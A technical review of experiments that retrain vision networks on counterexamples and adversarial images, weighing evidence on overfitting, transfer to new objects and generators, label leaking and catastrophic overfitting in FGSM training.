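Dreossi and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training halves, so we can't compute the overfitting gap from their results. Since precision can't exceed 100%, the held-out scores show only that the gap is at most 18.0 points for the network chosen in round 1, 17.8 for the one chosen in round 2, and 12.1 for the best network of round 3. We can't tell from these limits whether a network memorised all of its training images or none of them.

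The choice of networks is another problem. Dreossi and colleagues say that they searched against the network with the highest average precision and recall, but they don't say on which test set. In the second round, the chosen network has the lowest precision and recall of the four on the original test set, but the highest on both sets of counterexamples. Of the published scores, only those on the held-out counterexamples could have led to this choice. The second held-out set therefore probably helped to select this network, so some of its lead on that set, where its precision is 82.2%, may be luck.

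Chance could have affected these scores considerably. Each figure is an average over five experiments, but the paper gives no measure of their spread, and the scores don't vary regularly with the number of counterexamples. In round 3, adding 17% gave 87.9% precision on the newest set, while adding 35% gave 77.0%. The original network's precision on randomly sampled counterexamples also appears to have been measured twice, at 61.7% in the comparison of samplers and 69.6% in the loop. Retraining on 750 such images raised it by about 15 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

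This uncertainty also affects the evidence on forgetting. All four third-round networks have lower precision on the first held-out set than the chosen second-round network (71% to 84%, against 86.5%). Because that network was the best of its round, averages over all four networks in each round are a fairer comparison. Average precision on the first set falls from 80.1% in round 1 to 77.7% in round 2 and 75.7% in round 3, and average recall falls from 90.5% to 87.9% and then 86.4%. The decline suggests that later rounds partly undid the gains from the first, even though the first round's counterexamples were still in the training data. But a fall of about 4 points is small compared with the other variation, and every network remained better than the original on that set.

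The largest gap in the evidence is that all the training and test scenes combine the same 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. If scenes average two cars, each model appears about 80 times and each background about 43 times in the original training set alone. So neither the held-out sets nor the comparison of samplers can detect overfitting to these cars or to the way the program pastes them onto a road. Dreossi and colleagues deliberately used one generator so that all their data would come from the same source, and they left photographs of real roads to future work.

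### Search time as a measure of progress

The search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped a fourth search after more than 50 hours, without learning whether the failures would run out. They describe the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance in the network.

The slowdown in the search is also the paper's best evidence against overfitting, because it would not have happened if retraining had created as many failures as it corrected.

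Assuming each search aimed for the same number of counterexamples and tried scenes at the same speed, the failure rate would have fallen to 43% of its original value after one round, 23% after two and less than 12% after three. The original network failed on 103 of 10,000 random scenes, so the retrained networks would have failed on about 44, 24 and fewer than 12 per 10,000, respectively.

These figures are rough because Dreossi and colleagues don't state how many counterexamples each search collected. At their reported 30 seconds per counterexample, six hours would yield 720 images, but the largest addition to the training set and a test half of equal size would together need 1,500. They also don't report a search against a network retrained on extra ordinary scenes, whose errors might also have become harder to find.

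### Error tables

To find failures faster, Dreossi and colleagues recorded them in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature of the scene. For features without a natural order, such as the car model, they counted how often each value and combination appeared. The most common cars in the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat. The most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, all full of detail that produced false boxes.

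They then restricted the search to such scenes and retrained the original network on 250 of the resulting images. On the random test set, it reached 74.9% precision and 86.6% recall, close to the 76.3% and 86.7% reached after retraining on 750 randomly found counterexamples. Training on a narrower selection did not obviously narrow what the network learned. However, the cars and backgrounds in that selection are probably also common in the test set, because the test set consists of failures of the same original network.

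The analysis of numerical features is less convincing. It uses the first principal component, the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. Dreossi and colleagues explain that a small value in this component means the network is sensitive to that feature, but later treat large values for car position, brightness and contrast as signs of sensitivity. Neither interpretation accounts for how widely the sampler varied each feature.

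*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) describes another way to use patterns in failures, which is to turn them into rules for refining the program that generates scenes. The refined programs raised a car detector's failure rate on generated scenes from 34.7% to 87.2%. With a higher failure rate, collecting counterexamples requires generating fewer scenes, but the counterexamples are not necessarily good training data.

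### Retraining with VerifAI

In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built the search, the error tables and the retraining into a software toolkit. They offered three ways to choose training images: random rows of the error table, the rows most similar to one another, and new scenes based on principal components. They referred readers to the 2018 experiment for retraining results.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied the toolkit to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. Because these outputs are numbers rather than labels, success was judged by simulated runs. A run passed if the aircraft came within 1.5 metres of the centreline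 in ten seconds and stayed there. The original network passed 55% of about 4,000 runs. A network trained on the same number of new, randomly generated images passed 82%.

Fremont and colleagues then trained three versions of this improved network for 20 more epochs, each with 20% more images. The version trained with more random images, a control that the road-scene experiment lacked, passed 85% of runs. The second version, trained with images from a distribution that cross-entropy sampling had concentrated on failures, passed 82%, no better than before. The third, trained with images of a runway intersection that was a known trouble spot, passed only 73%.

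The failure images lacked variety because the sampler had placed about 79% of its probability on a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The network did better, passing 86% of runs, when Fremont and colleagues generated a whole new training set with extra images from the two most difficult stretches. However, it did worse on the rest of the runway than networks trained on evenly spread images. They completed only one cycle of searching and retraining, so the experiment cannot show whether further rounds would have made up for the narrow selection.

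*Scenic* (2018), which introduced the scene-description language used in VerifAI, reports a similar problem on a smaller scale. The experiment started from one image that a car detector got wrong and replaced 10% of the training data with new images related to it. Images made by ordinary augmentation of the original made the detector worse, presumably because it overfitted to slight variants of the same picture, while images from broader scenarios built around the failure improved the detector.

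### Later experiments

By contrast, accuracy on ordinary scenes fell when Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues retrained the same detector, squeezeDet, in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019). They used gradients computed through a renderer to adjust a car's position, rotation and shape so that the network's error rose, then replaced a quarter of the training images with the results. Mean average precision, a standard summary of a detector's accuracy, rose from 65.9% to 72.8% on counterexamples and fell from 99.4% to 84.7% on ordinary images. Replacing images rather than adding to them may account for some of the loss.

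Jain and colleagues also tested image classifiers with new searches, this time counting unsuccessful attempts as correct answers. Retrained versions of ResNet-50 correctly classified 89% to 96% of images from searches against the original network. When the search ran against the retrained networks, their accuracy was between 33% and 86%, depending on the training and testing methods. A gradient-based search can find rare failures that random sampling would take days to reach, so the long search times in the 2018 experiment don't guarantee resistance to a gradient-based search.

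In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of such a loop on real driving data, using a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. In each round they selected the 75 of 150 validation scenes on which the detector did worst. A language-model agent edited similar scenes from the training data, changing the weather or adding the kinds of object that the detector missed, and a video generator turned the edited scenes into labelled training clips.

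Mean average precision on the validation scenes was 39.8% with real data alone, 44.2% after one round and 46.0% after three. Regenerating the training scenes without targeting failures gave 41.9%, using almost twice as many synthetic frames as the three targeted rounds. The test images are real recordings, so fitting the generator's style alone would not have raised the score. But Yao and colleagues used the same 150 scenes to choose the targets and to measure the result. They never trained on those scenes, but each round targeted weaknesses found in them, so a separate test set would be needed to tell how much of the gain is specific to those scenes.

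*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a training loop for driving models that includes precautions against narrow training data. Each round sets the number of new scenarios of each type based on the model's failure rate for that type on a development set. The loop treats rates below 5% as 5%, so types that the model already handles still appear. Up to 10% of the generated data comes from earlier rounds.

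Gains can also shrink quickly from round to round. *RePair* (2026) generates training pairs from failures in matching images with captions. The share of images for which the correct caption ranked first rose from 62.64% to 63.02% after one further round and to 63.11% after another. The gains could be shrinking because failures are becoming rarer or because the model is increasingly fitting its generator, and scores on a single test collection are not enough to tell which.

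## When the gain does not reach new objects or new searches

Dreossi and colleagues tested on new images, but the cars in them had also appeared in the training images. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier on objects it hadn't trained on, and most of the improvement from retraining disappeared.

### Thirty objects in unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought 3D models of 30 objects, one for each of 30 ImageNet classes found in traffic, such as a school bus, a taxi and a traffic light. Google's classifier Inception-v3 recognised them 83% of the time from ordinary angles. They then rotated each object randomly around three axes and placed it at random positions in front of the camera, against one plain grey background. They rendered a million of these images per object under each of three lighting settings. Inception-v3's median accuracy across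 the 30 objects was 3.09%.

For each object, they took 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, added 1,300 to the training data and held out 50. They then retrained AlexNet, an older classifier that had misclassified a median of 99.9% of these images. After retraining, AlexNet correctly classified 96.7% of the held-out images, which showed the same objects as the training images.

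Alcorn and colleagues then rendered a million new random poses of each of the 30 training objects, and of seven new objects from the same classes as seven of the 30. The median error on the training objects fell from 99.67% for the ordinary AlexNet to 6.7% for the retrained one, but on the new objects it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Errors made with high confidence (at least 70%) fell from 87.8% to 1.9% on the training objects, and from 48.2% to 33.3% on the new ones.

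The network recognised the 30 objects in a vast number of poses that were new to it, so it had learned those particular objects and not just memorised individual images. The test used only seven objects, but an unlucky choice of objects can't explain a gap of more than 80 points.

The experiment's design may have made this outcome more likely. The counterexamples of each object got their own class, which added 30 classes to the original 1,000, and an answer counted as correct if it matched either the object's original class or its extra one. Alcorn and colleagues suggest that the network may have used the grey background to tell the extra classes from the original ones. It would then have had only 30 objects to tell apart, and could have done so by features other than shape, such as colour. A network that recognised the background and then guessed at random among the 30 would be right 3.3%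 of the time on a new object. The median was 10.8%, so a little of what the network learned about buses in general seems to have carried over.

The extra classes may also explain some of the fall in high-confidence errors on new objects, because when a network splits its probability between an original class and an extra one, each is less likely to reach 70%.

Alcorn and colleagues thought training on many more objects might help. They couldn't test this because no large public collection of 3D models was good enough.

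### A thousand objects

Five years later, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) assembled such a collection for *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. It has 1,000 3D objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They used 90% of the objects for training and the other 10% for testing. Their search moves the camera rather than the object. For each object, it learns a probability distribution over camera positions that make the classifier fail, and the training program draws new views from that distribution. The table gives accuracy in percent for two networks, ResNet-50 and the more recent ViT-B/16.

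| Training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60 | 8.98 | 92.88 | 29.10 |
| + usual views of the objects | 85.76 | 19.30 | 92.78 | 46.48 |
| + random views | 85.82 | 33.52 | 92.78 | 67.34 |
| + adversarial views | 85.70 | 59.61 | 92.56 | 83.13 |

The row for random views is a control that most of these experiments lack. ResNet-50 gained about 25 points from training on the objects at random angles, and another 26 from training on the angles that were hardest for it. For ViT-B/16, random views added 38 points and choosing difficult views added another 16. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

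In Ruan and colleagues' test, the gain did reach new objects. Alcorn and colleagues had predicted that using more objects would help, and that may be the reason, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Ruan and colleagues kept the original class labels, so the network had no extra classes to separate by their background. They updated the difficult views during training. They also restricted two of the three rotation angles, while Alcorn and colleagues allowed any orientation, including some in which a person might struggle to name the object. It is unclear from Ruan and colleagues' description whether they repeated the search against each retrained network, so the table is evidence about new objects but not necessarily about new searches.

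The improvement was much smaller on images from other sources. On ImageNet-V, an earlier collection of adversarial views, ResNet-50 rose from 28.15% to 38.96%. On video frames of real shoes, cameras, mugs, chairs and computers, it gained between about 0.5 and 5.5 points. Real videos mostly show ordinary views, and the original network already scored 97.67% on mugs, so a large gain was impossible for them. High starting accuracy doesn't explain the small gain on chairs, where accuracy rose from 38.82% to 39.75%.

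Ruan and colleagues also published ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 adversarial views. Their retrained ViT-B/16 scores 75.49% on it, while the best of 40 other models scores 29.37%. But the retrained network had trained on 900 of the benchmark's 1,000 objects, so the results on the 100 held-out objects are a more reliable measure of the gain on new objects. The extended version of the paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), gives scores for more retrained networks, and the same overlap affects all of them.

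*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people were still much better at recognizing objects in unusual poses than every system tested except Google's Gemini.

### Images from another generator

Splitting by object leaves the renderer the same on both sides. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, prove that in the worst case no test on generated images can make up for this. Let $Q$ be the distribution of generated images and $P$ that of real ones, with two possible labels, and suppose that the same rule gives the correct label in both. If the two distributions have no images in common, a flexible enough family of classifiers contains an $h$ whose error on $Q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, while

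$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) \ge 1 - \mathrm{err}_P(y^*) - \varepsilon$$

Here $y^*$ is the best possible classifier. If $y^*$ makes no mistakes, $h$ is wrong on nearly every real image.

The proof constructs a target classifier that gives the right label wherever generated images can occur and the wrong one wherever real images can occur. This target matches the ideal classifier on every generated image, so even infinitely many of them would reveal no difference between the two. This is true even if the generated images look almost real, because two distributions can be very close without overlapping. The guarantee requires the further assumption that neither the classifier's output nor the true label probabilities change too abruptly between similar images.

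Odunlami and colleagues used 32,200 images from four generators to show that, in practice, a classifier can have an error of at most 0.5% on generated images but 99.25% on real ones. They deliberately constructed this classifier as a worst case. Among networks trained in the ordinary way, those with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on real ones. A held-out set from the same generator is therefore informative, but a good score on it does not guarantee a good score on real photographs.

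Detectors of AI-generated images show most clearly how much accuracy drops when the generator changes. In *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images*, Niu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning, without any search for failures, to train a network to separate real photographs from the output of one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The network reached 100% accuracy on that generator and 99.9% on its next version. Accuracy was 88.6% on images from Midjourney, and only 68.0% and 67.1% on two less similar generators, ADM and BigGAN, where guessing would give about 50%.

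Average accuracy over all eight generators in the test peaked within the first 1,000 training steps and then gradually declined, while accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 kept rising. Testing only on a held-out half of the Stable Diffusion images would have missed the decline. When Niu and colleagues covered the most finely textured patches of each training image, accuracy rose to 91.5% on ADM and 99.0% on BigGAN. Much of what the network had learned from the uncovered images was therefore probably the texture that Stable Diffusion leaves behind.

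Training on more generators helps, but detectors still need testing on new ones. In *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), each detector was trained on all the generators but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy fell only slightly, though the method gives the detector ten examples of each class to compare with. The paper still describes very different unseen generators as a challenge.

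A retraining loop can also produce gains that reach new generators. In *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an image editor learns to alter real photographs to fool the current detector, and the detector then trains on each photograph together with its altered copy. All three rounds of detector training used the same source photographs, but a newly trained editor altered them again for the second and third. The researchers removed any photograph that closely matched an image in their test sets. Accuracy on one outside benchmark rose from 69.6% before the loop to 72.1%, 76.0% and 79.5% after the three rounds. It also rose in every round on images from ten families of generators absent from training, even though those images were wholly artificial and the training images were edited photographs. Because each altered copy keeps the content and resolution of its source, the detector had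 few clues to learn other than the traces of editing.

### Fifteen networks and a new search each time

The experiments so far change the source of the test images, whereas a fresh search runs the same generator against the retrained network. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) did this repeatedly with "fooling images", which people can't recognize as anything but a network confidently assigns to a class.

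The images come from an evolutionary search. A small function computes the colour of each pixel from its coordinates, using building blocks such as sine waves, so the images tend to be symmetrical and repetitive. For every class, the search keeps the image that the network has given the highest probability so far. At each step it picks one of these images, changes its function at random and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the kept image in any class where it gets a higher probability.

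Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged data, and then evolved new images to fool the new network. On MNIST they did this until they had fourteen retrained networks in addition to the original. The extra class started with 6,000 images and grew by 1,000 each time, until it made up about a quarter of the training data.

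Evolution still produced images that the retrained networks misclassified. After 200 generations, the original network's median confidence in its evolved images was 99.99%. The retrained networks' medians varied between 72.5% and 99.97% with no downward trend, and the last network's was 99.15%.

The last network had nevertheless learned the old fooling images very well. It made about 97 errors (0.79%) on a validation set of 12,300 images. Of these errors, 95 were on the 10,000 ordinary digits, which leaves about two on the 2,300 fooling images held out from earlier rounds. This test was fairly easy, because half of the fooling images came from the first generation of evolution, and some held-out ones may have come from the same runs as training images. Even so, the accuracy of about 99.9% on held-out fooling images did not reveal that a new search would still fool the network.

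On ImageNet, a single round of retraining had much more effect. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and found that retraining didn't help without this imbalance. The median confidence that evolution reached in 5,000 generations fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For comparison, the original network's median confidence on real photographs was 60.3%. The error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

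### When a generator's style is the right answer

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the two results differ because their evolved images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. The kind of function that generates these images can closely imitate a digit's few smooth strokes on a plain background, but it can't easily produce the irregular detail of a photograph. An ImageNet network can therefore reject both past and future fooling images by learning what images from such functions look like, while an MNIST network has no such simple rule to learn.

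On the website PicBreeder, people evolve images with the same encoding as the generator by picking the ones they like. The retrained ImageNet network put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images into the fooling class, although it had not been trained on pictures like these. So it had learned the generator's style, which was the right thing to learn for this task because every image from the generator belonged in the fooling class.

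The same 45 answers would be mistakes if the task were to identify what the pictures show. People had bred the PicBreeder images to look like things and given them names, and the original network's first answer was often related to the name. In most retraining loops, the style doesn't indicate the label, because one renderer draws both the buses and the traffic lights. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, the grey background showed that an image belonged to one of the 30 extra classes but not which one, so it falls between these cases.

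Learning the style of the fooling images also protects a network only against that style. Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images in two other ways, by evolving each pixel separately and by following the gradient, but they tested the retrained networks only on images made with the encoding used in training.

### Retraining on DeepFool images

The contrast between results on held-out images and results from a fresh search is even clearer for perturbed photographs. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with four methods. For each method, they added 50,000 perturbed images to the training data, retrained the network once and attacked it again.

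DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to find a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. In the table, the success rate is the share of images on which the attack fools the network.

| Attack | Success before retraining | Accuracy on held-out perturbed images | Success after retraining |
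|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.13% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.80% | 99% |
| FGSM | 92.82% | 90.24% | 44.72% |
| One fixed pattern added to every image | 82% | 91.09% | 13% |

The held-out column is nearly the same for all four attacks and close to the network's 92% on unperturbed images, but the new attack's success ranges from 13% to 99%. The 10,000 held-out images were apparently made from test photographs, so even splitting the images by source would not have revealed this difference. By contrast, the network that Alcorn and colleagues retrained did well on a million new random poses of each familiar object but failed on new objects. A researcher therefore needs to test on both new objects and new searches.

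Thakur and colleagues say DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner still succeed because they can use the retrained network's gradients. FGSM can use them too, but it takes only one step, and the researchers attribute its lower success to this simplicity. They classify the fixed pattern as an attack without access to the gradients, so the last row is closer to a test on old counterexamples than to a new search.

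Both DeepFool numbers need careful interpretation. The 90.13% may have little to do with what the network learned from the counterexamples. DeepFool moves an image only just across the decision boundary, so almost any retraining that shifts the boundary slightly could put many of these images back on the correct side. Thakur and colleagues did not retrain a control network without the perturbed images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

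DeepFool's 99% success rate is also weaker evidence against retraining than it seems. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and continues until the label changes, so it will succeed against nearly any network, including one that has become much harder to fool. Any improvement would show up as larger perturbations, but Thakur and colleagues report only how often the attack succeeded. The FGSM result is easier to interpret because the perturbation limit was the same before and after retraining.

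### Memorised examples and remaining errors

A network that fails under a new search may have memorised its training examples, or it may have learned a general correction that fixes only some of its errors. An attack succeeds if it finds just one weakness per image, so its success rate can stay high even when the network has improved a great deal.

Suppose that each photograph has $k$ separate perturbations that fool the original network, and that retraining corrects each of them with probability $q$, independently of the others and of whether it was in the training data. The chance that a thorough search still finds at least one is

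$$1 - q^k$$

With $k = 50$ and $q = 0.9$, this is 99.5%. The retrained network would score 90% on both the old counterexamples it trained on and the held-out ones, so its overfitting gap would be zero. These invented numbers are close to what Thakur and colleagues measured for DeepFool, yet the example involves no memorisation. Real weaknesses aren't independent, and retraining may correct them together or not at all, but the example shows why a 99% success rate alone can't establish whether the network has overfitted.

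Random sampling would give a very different impression of the same network. If the 50 weaknesses were equally easy to hit, the failure rate would drop by 90%. This may partly explain the contrast between the random searches by Dreossi and colleagues and the gradient-based ones by Jain and colleagues.

Memorisation has to be measured separately, by the overfitting gap. The last MNIST network had a held-out accuracy of about 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a gap. It failed on fooling images unlike the ones evolution had found before.

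Retraining may also have corrected the old errors and created new ones. To check this, a researcher can show the new counterexamples to the old network. If the old network also gets them wrong, the errors existed before retraining and the first search missed them. If it gets them right, the errors appeared during retraining. Some new errors will appear after any retraining, so this check also needs a control network. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Thakur and colleagues report this comparison, so their fresh searches show that errors were still easy to find, but not how many were new.

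## Fitting the attack instead of the task

Searching again for misclassified images can also make a retrained network look safer than it is. If the network was trained on a single-step attack such as FGSM, that attack may stop finding failures that remain. The network then correctly classifies almost every image the attack produces, even from new photographs, so the overfitting gap is close to zero. A stronger attack under the same limit on changes to the image can still fool the network nearly every time. This happens even in adversarial training, which rarely repeats a generated image.

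### FGSM before and after training

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with FGSM, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits. After adversarial training with FGSM, the network misclassified 17.9% under a new FGSM attack. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from the direction of the perturbations.

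The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the images made against the ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images made against the adversarially trained one, less than half its error rate on images made against itself.

An attack that uses a network's own gradient should do more damage than one aimed at a different network. Here it caused a slightly lower error rate (17.9% against 19.6%), possibly because training had weakened the attack as well as strengthening the network.

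Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on one-step attacks and tested it on FGSM images made against other networks. Its accuracy was 66.7% on images made against a network with ordinary training and 82.7% on images made against one with the same adversarial training. They suggest that adversarial training changes the gradient at the original image so that it points towards less harmful perturbations.

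### Label leaking

On ImageNet, FGSM perturbations even began to raise the network's accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception-v3 on batches in which half the photographs were perturbed. The table gives accuracy in percent when the same attack was used for training and testing, with perturbation limits on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

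| Attack | Unperturbed | Limit 2 | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

After FGSM training, the network was about 10 to 12 percentage points more accurate on perturbed photographs than on ordinary ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. The FGSM formula uses the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label, which the network can learn to use.

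A linear classifier with two classes shows how the information gets in. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the classifier choose +1 when the score $w \cdot x + b$ is positive. To raise the loss, FGSM adds

$$\delta = -\epsilon \, y \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

Every image of one class therefore receives the same pattern, and every image of the other class receives its negative. The linear classifier can't benefit from this, because the pattern always pushes its score towards the wrong class. A network with more layers could use some of its units to detect the pattern and infer the label from it. In a deep network, the pattern varies from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a pattern generated in a single step is still predictable enough for the network to recognise.

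Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the correct label but misclassifies the corresponding image perturbed without it. Label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. For testing, the researchers recommend using the network's most likely answer in the attack formula instead of the correct label.

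Label leaking also affected the MNIST network from the 2014 experiment, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits, far too few to explain its improvement. On ImageNet, stopping the leak did not produce a network that resisted stronger attacks. The network trained on steps towards the least likely class had about 74% accuracy against that attack at a limit of 16. Against a multi-step version, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with ordinary training.

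### How a single-step attack stops working

Kurakin and colleagues tested networks after training had finished. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter identified a failure that happens during training. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, often within an epoch, while accuracy against FGSM stays high or rises. Researchers now call this catastrophic overfitting.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loss around an image changes as this happens. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line from the original image to the FGSM image, so a single step finds a perturbation close to the worst one. Shortly before the collapse, the loss begins to curve. The decision boundary bends around both the original image and the FGSM image, and images in a region between them become increasingly easy to misclassify.

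Suppose the loss is 0.3 at the original image, rises to 5 a quarter of the way to the FGSM image, and falls to 0.1 at the FGSM image. FGSM goes there in one step and returns an image with a lower loss than the original. PGD takes small steps, reaches the peak and stays near it. Training uses only the loss at the FGSM image, so it doesn't directly lower the peak.

Teymourian and colleagues tested this idea by varying the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained with a limit of 8. Accuracy remained high for a step of 6 but fell sharply for a step of 2, so a smaller perturbation in the same direction did more damage. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained with one fixed limit became robust only at that limit, so they drew a random limit for each image.

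Starting FGSM from a random point also varies the perturbations, and Wong and colleagues showed that this can prevent the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues go further by choosing a random step size for each pixel and adjusting the largest permitted step to the curvature of the loss.

### Weight drift

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a limit of 8 and recorded the collapse in much finer detail by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

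This similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, which gave a short warning. The network tended to fail first on images where it gave the correct class only a small lead. Researchers who test a network only once per epoch would miss the gradual decline and see a sudden drop.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, updated after every batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

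A network with these averaged weights kept its accuracy against PGD at 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. To compare the two sets of weights, Pan moved in a straight line from one to the other:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Pan reran the FGSM attack at each point along the line, and the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. After the collapse, moving from the averaged weights to the current ones removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy against PGD, mostly in the last part of the line. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training does nothing to bring them back.

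This evidence is weakened by the fact that the last 100 updates make up only about 5% of the running average, so the averaged network would probably survive a collapse that takes 100 batches, whatever the cause. Better evidence comes from 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in a published benchmark. In seven of them, the averaged network did not collapse within 100 epochs.

Pan's training also used label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability on the wrong classes. With the usual formula and Pan's setting of 0.4, even a perfect network has a loss of about 1.44, while one that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a change of 7.5% covers a substantial part of that range, and the path is less flat than it seems.

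### Resetting the weights

Pan's remedy resets the network to its averaged weights when accuracy against PGD on a small validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs for an original image and its perturbed version. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

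Only one of those four runs triggered any resets, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. A more direct test repeated the run that needed resets. It finished at 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the average was already damaged, and the run finished at 7.94%.

Resets didn't fix plain FGSM training, which finished at 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights. Pan explains that the weights drift steadily in one direction in this setting and pull the average along with them. But the evidence for a flat path comes from a line search that also used plain FGSM training. Pan didn't report a line search for the setting where resets work.

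### Backdoors and concentrated gradients

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation closer to label leaking in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. An attacker plants a backdoor in a network through its training data, so that a particular pattern, the trigger, produces a chosen answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and that the network processes this trigger separately from the ordinary content of the image.

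To test this, they penalised patterns shared by the FGSM perturbations of one class. On CIFAR-10, with random starts and a perturbation limit of 16, the penalty raised the final accuracy of single-step training against 50-step PGD from 0% to 21%. They also found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the average of their layer, and penalising these outliers prevented the collapse in all three runs. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on ordinary images restored it for a time, but it tended to collapse again.

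One of Zhao and colleagues' measurements fits this explanation poorly. They could tell the perturbations of different classes apart in a stable network, but in the collapsed network the classes overlapped completely. If the perturbations had become strong signals of the class, they should have been easier to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation. The penalty's success isn't decisive either, since the penalty may have prevented the collapse just by making the perturbations more varied.

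Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look for the cause in the gradient. They estimate how many pixel values contribute substantially to a gradient $g$ with

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}\right)^2$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is 3,072 if they all affect the loss equally and 1 if only one does. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so when a few values dominate the gradient, most of the perturbation goes to values that hardly affect the loss. The cosine between the gradient and the FGSM direction is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/3072}$, which is about 0.31 when $\mathrm{PR}_1$ is 300.

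Mehouachi and Jabari found that this measure dropped sharply when the network collapsed. The timing links the two events but doesn't show which caused the other. They also observed a collapse with a per-pixel limit of 8 but none with an $\ell_2$ limit of 32. This comparison is limited because the perturbations also differed greatly in size. An FGSM perturbation with a per-pixel limit of 8 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 443, nearly 14 times the $\ell_2$ limit of 32.

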